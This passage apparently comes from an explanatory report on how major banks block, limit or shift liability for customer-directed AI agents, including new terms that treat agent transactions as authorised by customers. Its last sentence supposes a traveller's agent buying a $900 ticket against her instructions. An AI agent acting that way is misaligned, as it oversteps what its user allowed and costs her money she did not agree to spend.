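*Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup do not let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials and move money. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week, which is a small number for a company of its size. The banks still let customers give outside services read-only access to information such as their balances. This policy roughly follows the distinction between actions people can undo and actions they can't, since an agent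 with read-only access can't move money.

The banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's savings from an account paying about 0.1% to one paying 3.3% or more, and by one estimate, such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. Many customers would welcome the transfer if their agent suggested it, so a ban on outside agents blocks good advice as well as bad overrides.

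Wells Fargo allows outside agents but makes customers bear the risk. Under terms that took effect on 24 November 2026, it treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer and accepts no duty to monitor what agents do. Under a JPMorgan Chase agreement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access likewise authorises everything it does. If the traveller's agent used an account with terms like these to buy the $900 ticket against her instructions, the bank would treat the purchase as authorised by her.
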